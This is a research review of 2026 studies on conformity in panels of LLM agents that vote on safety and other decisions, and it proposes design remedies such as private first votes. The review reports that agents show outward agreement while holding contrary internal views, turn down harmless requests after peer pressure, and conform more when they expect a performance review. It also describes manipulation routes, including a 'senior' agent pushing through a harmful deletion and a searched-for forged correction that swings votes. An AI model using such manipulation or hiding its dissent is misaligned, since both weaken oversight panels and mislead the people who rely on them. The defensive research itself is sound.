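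The models were far easier to push towards caution than away from it. When their peers disagreed with them, they adopted a peer verdict of "unsafe" 75.3% of the time, but a verdict of "safe" only 16.8% of the time. As a result, the panel's rate of missing harmful items barely rose, from 6.3% to 7.7%. On the database panel, a visible run of mistaken votes would probably block many harmless requests but let through few harmful ones.

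A claim of seniority was more dangerous. When a single "senior" reviewer called a harmful item safe, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned a correct verdict 99.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B did so 75.8% of the time. Two other models did so in about a third of cases, and the remaining two never did. An agent with a senior title could therefore get a harmful deletion approved if the others saw its vote before casting their own.

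Hu and Qu wrote the peers' lines themselves, and note that their test doesn't separate the effect of having peers from the effect of reading a suggested answer. According to *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), most of the conformity in such tests occurs even when the answer isn't attributed to anyone. If so, the system has to hide earlier votes, not just who cast them.

Most of this research tested older models, and newer ones vary in how often they change their verdicts. Hu and Qu also tested four OpenAI models, all small or old by the standards of late 2026. After the misleading message, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to "unsafe" on every harmless item that it had first judged correctly. Depending on the dataset, GPT-4o mini did so on 78% to 95% of such items, GPT-4.1 mini on 8% to 20%, and the more recent GPT-5.4 mini on 12% to 58%. In the one open model where they tested it, an instruction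 to think independently restored only 44% of the changed verdicts, so hiding the votes is a more dependable remedy than telling agents to ignore them.

The size of the visible majority matters too. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that made a decision after reading five peers' answers and arguments. Most models withstood one or two peers arguing for a wrong answer, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. When all five argued for a wrong answer, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. Longer arguments for the wrong answer also reduced accuracy more.

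Those peers had instructions to mislead, unlike honest voters. In the simulated elections of *PoliticalSim* (2026), the vote counts came from a real first round among the agents. When agents running Llama 3.1 8B saw no counts, their votes spread over effectively four candidates, which suggests that they followed one another when they did see counts. So the effect seems to occur without scripted peers, though they may exaggerate it.

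### Private first votes and disclosure afterwards

An agent can also follow a majority that doesn't exist. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) wrote 480 cases in areas such as financial compliance and workplace safety. In each case, four agents had to decide whether to proceed with an action, block it or defer it for review. In one, a $5 million bank transfer passed through several new, anonymous digital wallets. The client had complete paperwork but gave a vague explanation, so the right decision was to defer.

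The agents first decided alone. They then read comments, supposedly from colleagues, that hinted at a wrong decision without stating any votes. After the comments they decided again and guessed what the other agents privately thought. In a separate condition, they saw the comments together with the others' actual private decisions. All nine models became less accurate after the comments alone. Six of them show the range:

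| Model | Correct alone | Correct after the comments | Correct after also seeing the private decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 61.2% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80.1% | 57.9% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 73.1% | 42.1% | 72.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 59.8% | 56.1% |

In 47.3% of cases with the weakest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the number of correct agents fell from at least three out of four to at most one. The agents also misjudged one another, with Gemini 3.5 Flash agents wrong about the private majority among the other three 77.1% of the time. Sheshanarayana and colleagues caution that these wrong guesses may not have caused the wrong decisions.

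The results support collecting votes before agents read anything from one another. They also support disclosing those votes afterwards if the agents have read comments, since the actual votes correct a false impression of the group. But the private decisions were usually right about three times in four, so agents may have recovered simply by following them. Llama 3.1 8B did not recover, but it also did badly after neutral comments (57.2% correct), so extra text of any kind may have confused it.

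After disclosure, eight of the nine models were within two percentage points of their accuracy when answering alone. A panel that counted its private votes and stopped would have done about as well as one that went through comments, disclosure and another vote. Disclosure is more useful when agents hold different evidence, such as when only one agent has looked for a backup. The system could then show the count and the evidence without showing how each agent voted, although on a panel of five the count alone can reveal a good deal about individual votes.

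Discussion after a private vote helps only if agents say that they disagree. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, gave agents different clues and asked each for two answers per round, one for the group and one that, according to the prompt, nobody would see. In their model of such a group, *c* is the share of agents in disagreement with the majority who state its answer anyway. Of those, a share *a* also adopt that answer in private. The net rate at which open disagreement moves agents towards the truth is *γ*. A correct minority grows when

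$$(1-c)\,\gamma > c\,a, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad c < \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}.$$

With *γ* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, discussion can correct a mistaken majority only if fewer than about 55% of the dissenters hide their disagreement. The formula describes a large group, so it is only a rough guide for five agents. In tests with nine models, discussion helped less the further a group was above its own threshold. Agents hid more disagreement when instructed to value cohesion and less when instructed to answer honestly.

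A secret vote after the discussion may be too late. In a follow-up with four models, making agents always state their private answers improved the results only for GPT-4o mini. The other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private. Reasoning models often adopted the majority's answer in both. This seems to conflict with Soffer and colleagues' finding that reasoning reduces conformity. But their models could often solve the problem alone, while agents that hold only some of the clues have a good reason to take other answers seriously.

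A model can state agreement with its peers while still internally representing information that points to its original answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models two-step questions, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Three scripted peers then gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. The share of answers that changed to match the peers ranged from 8% for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B. By decoding the models' internal activity, Ni and Zou found that three of the four models still represented the original middle step, here Spain, while giving the peers' answer. They don't treat this as proof of what a model believes.

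One control experiment gives a practical reason to record each agent's private vote and keep it in the agent's view. Qwen3.5-4B gave in to its peers 8% of the time when it could see its own first answer, but 89% of the time when it saw only a note saying that it had submitted one.

### Telling an agent that its vote is secret

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a secret ballot. Six models took part in an imaginary 20-person meeting that had to choose between displaying an apple and a banana. Each model was given a private preference for one fruit and told that several colleagues preferred the other. The prompt said either that the ballot was secret or that everyone in the group would see the model's name and vote.

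When four colleagues took the other side, four of the six models followed them more often if the ballot was named than if it was anonymous. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the names, but it followed its colleagues much more often when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Four other models also conformed more under that prompt, to varying degrees. Four models conformed more when they expected to keep working with the same colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B didn't respond to any of these changes.

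The wording of a prompt can make some agents vote differently in secret. The experiment doesn't show whether they vote better, because the question about fruit has no right answer and going along with colleagues on it is harmless. The experiment also involved no actual performance review. Bito and colleagues ran each prompt 120 times, but they set most of the models to give nearly the same answer every time, so the repetitions add little evidence.

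The result about reviews suggests that even in a sealed vote, an agent may still agree with the others to be safe if it expects an auditor to judge its vote. Bito and colleagues didn't tell the models what the review would reward, and nobody appears to have tested whether agents conform less when told that only correct votes count.

Tests in which agents have nothing to lose may also overstate how much they favor one another. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), agents in two arbitrary groups divided up points. Group labels shifted the division by a median of about 6 points when agents gave up nothing by giving, but by only about 2 when they could keep the points for themselves. The effect of shared history grew over the rounds, adding roughly 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of 15 models. The agents were giving points, not voting, but the results suggest that a panel whose agents remember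 one another could behave differently from a group that meets once.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five simulated agents shared a fishery and voted on laws that could remove one of them. In a small side experiment, agents voted on a fixed law of this kind and wrote a public reason for their vote. Some first received a threat, an offer of a reward for silence, or a promise of protection if they spoke openly. None of these clearly changed approval of the law. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, because its 672 ballots from four models were spread over many conditions.

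An audience may have affected the models' stated reasons more than their votes. Some responses reported an ethical concern privately but used no moral language in public. When the fishery could no longer feed everyone, letting the models reason at length raised the share of these responses by about 19 percentage points. Rehm measured this with keywords, so the result shows that the wording differed, but not that the models intended to hide anything.

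False information had a much larger effect. Rehm ran an automated search for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash approve the law, scoring each attempt by the votes it produced. The highest-scoring message was a forged official correction claiming that the shortage was fatal, that the member had agreed to leave and that support was guaranteed. On ballots not used in the search, it raised approval from 3 out of 40 to 37 out of 40. Because the search relies on the votes after each attempt, a requester could run it against each agent on a panel only if the requester could read the ballots.
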